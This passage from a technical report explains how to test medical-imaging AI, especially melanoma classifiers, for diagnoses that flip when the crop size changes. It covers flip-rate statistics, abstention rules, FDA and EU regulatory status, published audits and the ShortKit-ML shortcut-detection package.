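5. Add controls: small shifts and rotations of the whole photograph, a black frame that hides nothing and, if there are flips to explain, a network retrained on masked images.
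6. Report recall at each size and the share of images that flip, separately for melanomas and harmless moles. Then break both down by hospital, camera and patient group.
7. Have dermatologists review the confident reversals, leaving aside borderline flips.
8. Compare the results with acceptance limits written down at the start, and test the rule that decides when the software should give no answer.

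Unlike the advice for laboratory experiments, the fourth step lets the software magnify the mole when the box is tight, because a melanoma missed due to a change in scale still harms the patient. FDA recommends processing test data only in ways that represent real use, which argues against black borders in the main test. They can still be used in the controls.

If a retrained network gives stable predictions when the context size changes, the developer may have found a remedy. But the product under test is still the original network, and its unstable predictions should still count against it.

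Flip rates for individual hospitals will be imprecise. If each of four hospitals supplies 100 melanomas and one has five flips, the confidence interval for that hospital's flip rate runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. FDA doesn't expect a study to include enough patients for a firm conclusion about a subgroup unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. A hospital with 15 flips would still deserve a closer look.

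Reviewers should see both crops without knowing which led to which diagnosis, and record whether any relevant skin entered or left the view. Including some pairs with stable predictions would make it harder for them to guess which answer the developer wants. If they find a good reason for a change in diagnosis, such as a second patch of pigment at the edge of the wider crop, the developer may need to require a minimum margin around the lesion instead of changing the model.

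### Acceptance limits and abstaining

There is no established limit on how many flipped predictions are tolerable, so someone has to set one. It should probably be lower for a tool that sends patients home without seeing a doctor than for one that gives a dermatologist a second opinion.

The test should allow for chance. FDA generally doesn't accept a main analysis that ignores statistical uncertainty, and suggests comparing a confidence limit with the target. The melanoma tool's measured flip rate is 5%, but the top of its confidence interval is 7.6%, so it would pass if the developer had promised a rate below 8% and fail if the promise was below 6%. To meet a limit of 5%, it could have at most 11 flips among the 400 melanomas.

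The interval would be too narrow if some patients supplied several moles or photographs. FDA suggests resampling whole patients in such cases.

If some predictions still change with the crop, the model can be run on three crops of each photograph and give no answer when they disagree. A doctor then has to decide those cases without the tool. Withholding these answers makes the tool look better because the doubtful cases are left out of its score.

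In the case with flips in both directions, the tool always finds 328 of the melanomas, always misses 52, and changes its answer for 20. If it abstains on those 20, its recall on the rest is 328/380, or 86%, compared with 85% when it answers every time. But abstaining loses 12 melanomas that it would have found with the standard box.

When software rejects images for poor quality, FDA recommends a worst-case check that counts every rejected case as a failure. The same check suits abstentions, and here it gives a recall of 328/400, or 82%. Abstaining helps only if doctors find more than 12 of the 20 cancers themselves. It also adds to their work, because if predictions flip for 5% of the harmless moles too, doctors get 200 extra cases, of which 180 are harmless.

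An abstaining rule does nothing for the 52 melanomas that the tool misses with every box.

### What the rules require

No American or European rule appears to require a test across context sizes, as of late 2026.

| Rule or guideline | Status | Closest provision |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's draft guidance on AI devices | Recommendation | Check robustness to reasonably foreseeable changes in the input |
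| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Software must perform repeatably and reliably for its intended use |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Binding on many medical devices from August 2028 | Systems must be appropriately accurate and robust |
| STARD-AI, CLAIM, TRIPOD+AI | Reporting guidelines | Describe the data, the model and the tests |

In FDA guidance, "should" means FDA recommends something but doesn't require it, so manufacturers can choose another approach that satisfies the law. FDA still listed the document as a draft in July 2026. The final version was on FDA's "B-list" for the 2026 fiscal year, and FDA intends to publish B-list documents only as resources permit, according to *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*.

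A different crop is surely a foreseeable change in the input, so a reviewer could ask for a context test under FDA's draft. The draft also covers reproducibility, the agreement between repeated measurements under different conditions chosen in advance. Its examples of changes that can affect an image classifier include shifting and rotating the image, changing the light and adding noise. It mentions smartphone apps for skin lesions as a likely place for such problems, but doesn't mention crop width.

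American law requires manufacturers to manage risks and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Those reports are unlikely to reveal predictions that flip when the crop changes, because a doctor who sees the result for one crop has no reason to suspect that another would have given a different result.

A model that passes a context test can still fail it after an update. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that let manufacturers make agreed changes to an AI device without a new application each time. Such a plan could include a context test, especially if the update affects the program that crops the image.

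Vision-language models need an extra control. In August 2026, the FDA requested comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). One concern in the paper is that such devices can produce different outputs for similar inputs. Testers would therefore have to repeat the same question about the same crop to measure how often the answer changes even with identical input.

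According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which revises the EU's AI Act, postpones the rules for high-risk AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The rules cover devices that need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law. The revision also limits some of the AI Act's requirements where medical device law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to settle the details, so manufacturers don't yet know exactly which rules will apply to an imaging device.

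Another part of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* describes a December 2025 proposal to change medical device law. It would put some software in a lower risk class and let manufacturers rely on more evidence from computer-based studies. Context tests are computer-based studies, so accepting more of this evidence might make them more useful to manufacturers. The lower risk class could make them less useful if some imaging software no longer needed a notified body, because the AI Act's high-risk rules might then not apply to that software.

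The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on this reform, which isn't yet law, on 3 December 2026. The committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and medical device law, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report.

The reporting guidelines STARD-AI, CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI cover, respectively, studies of diagnostic accuracy, AI in medical imaging, and models that predict a diagnosis or outcome. They specify what researchers should report, so a study can follow all three without varying the image context. Reporting how the images were framed, and whether anyone tested other framings, would take researchers little extra effort.

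### Audits of products on the market

*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes the best-documented context failure in an approved product. A skin cancer system with European approval relied partly on gentian violet, a dye that surgeons use to mark skin. Investigators compared the system's outputs before and after marking the same patients' skin.

The comparison is convincing, but it was an experiment on one product and one cue, and it did not document harm to patients. There appears to be no published audit that varied context size in an approved imaging device, and no documented injury traced to such a fault. This lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a flipped prediction can easily go unnoticed.

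Older products were easier to audit than neural networks, which come with no description of the rules they follow. DeGrave cites the M1000 ImageChecker, which the FDA approved for mammograms in 1998. Its developers programmed it to look for clusters of at least three bright spots and for lines radiating from a common point. Manufacturers sometimes described such rules in their applications, so regulators could read what the software was supposed to use.

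Heatmaps are a poor substitute for testing a model on many patients and with different crops. DeGrave notes that several groups that built COVID-19 detectors published only one to three heatmaps. A few examples can't show how a model behaves across thousands of patients, and a heatmap for one crop doesn't show what the model would predict from another.

### ShortKit-ML

Developers can also look for shortcuts in the numbers that an encoder produces, before testing any diagnoses. Cajas and colleagues built ShortKit-ML, a free Python package, for this purpose. The user supplies the encoder's features E, the diagnoses Y, and a label A for each suspected cue, such as the patient's sex. The program looks for signs that

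I(E; A | Y) > 0

which means that the features still contain information about the cue after taking the diagnosis into account. It can do this without access to the model's internal workings, which would help a hospital that buys its software from a company.

Each detection method gives a score from 0 to 1, and the program counts how many scores exceed their thresholds. Requiring agreement guards against false positives, which three of the methods give. A rule that required at least 7 of 12 methods to agree produced no false positives on synthetic features with no shortcut. However, the rule misses faint cues, since only five methods detected the weakest planted shortcut.

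The researchers' adjusted counts may overstate the results for real X-rays. They exclude the three methods that always raised an alarm but keep a fourth, based on frequencies, that also always raised one once the features contained 512 numbers. The features of RAD-DINO, one of the chest X-ray encoders in the study, contain 768. For age and race in MIMIC-CXR, only two methods remained after the adjustment, and the frequency method was probably one of them.

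Disagreement between methods can also have more than one explanation. Simple classifiers recovered sex from the features but not race, although other methods flagged both. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the encoders store race in a more complicated form, but false alarms from the other methods might explain some of the difference.

The researchers caution that even a reliable alarm doesn't prove that a model relies on the cue or that patients are harmed. The program also needs a label for each suspected cue, so it can't find cues that nobody suspected.

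Feature tests have a more basic limitation for context size, because features from one crop don't show what the model would predict from another. A developer could compute features for narrow and wide crops and test the crop's width as the suspected cue, but almost any encoder's features would reveal the width, even if the diagnosis stayed the same. Running the complete model on both crops shows directly whether its prediction changes.

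### Are the extra tests worth it?

The main test takes little work because it needs no new patients or diagnoses. Making five crops of each of 4,000 photographs requires 20,000 predictions, which a modern computer can handle easily. If a doctor takes half a minute to draw a box, the 1,000 boxes needed to set the realistic range take about eight hours. Reviewing each reversed prediction takes longer, but there should be few of them.

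Retraining takes more resources and needs the original training data, which an outside auditor usually won't have. It makes sense to retrain only if the flip rate exceeds the limit and someone needs to know why.

The money for testing more crops may be better spent on recruiting more patients. More crops of the same 400 melanomas don't make the estimate of recall more precise, whereas another 400 patients from new hospitals would, and might expose other faults as well. A developer with too few cancers to measure recall properly should collect more before testing crops.

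Reducing the variation between doctors may also be easier than measuring it. The melanoma software could draw a standard box, and the doctor would only have to confirm that it contains the right mole. The test would then need to cover only the software's errors in placing the box, which are probably smaller than the differences between doctors.

The benefit is harder to estimate because nobody knows how often approved products give a different diagnosis when the image is framed differently. Young and colleagues' melanoma model gave inconsistent answers for 30% of lesions across ordinary repeat photographs, so the rate could be high in some products. Where doctors draw the box by hand, the main test takes so little work that a manufacturer would need a good reason to skip it. For software that reads whole CT scans taken with one fixed protocol, testing a few dozen scans with a slightly narrower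 field of view would be a reasonable start.
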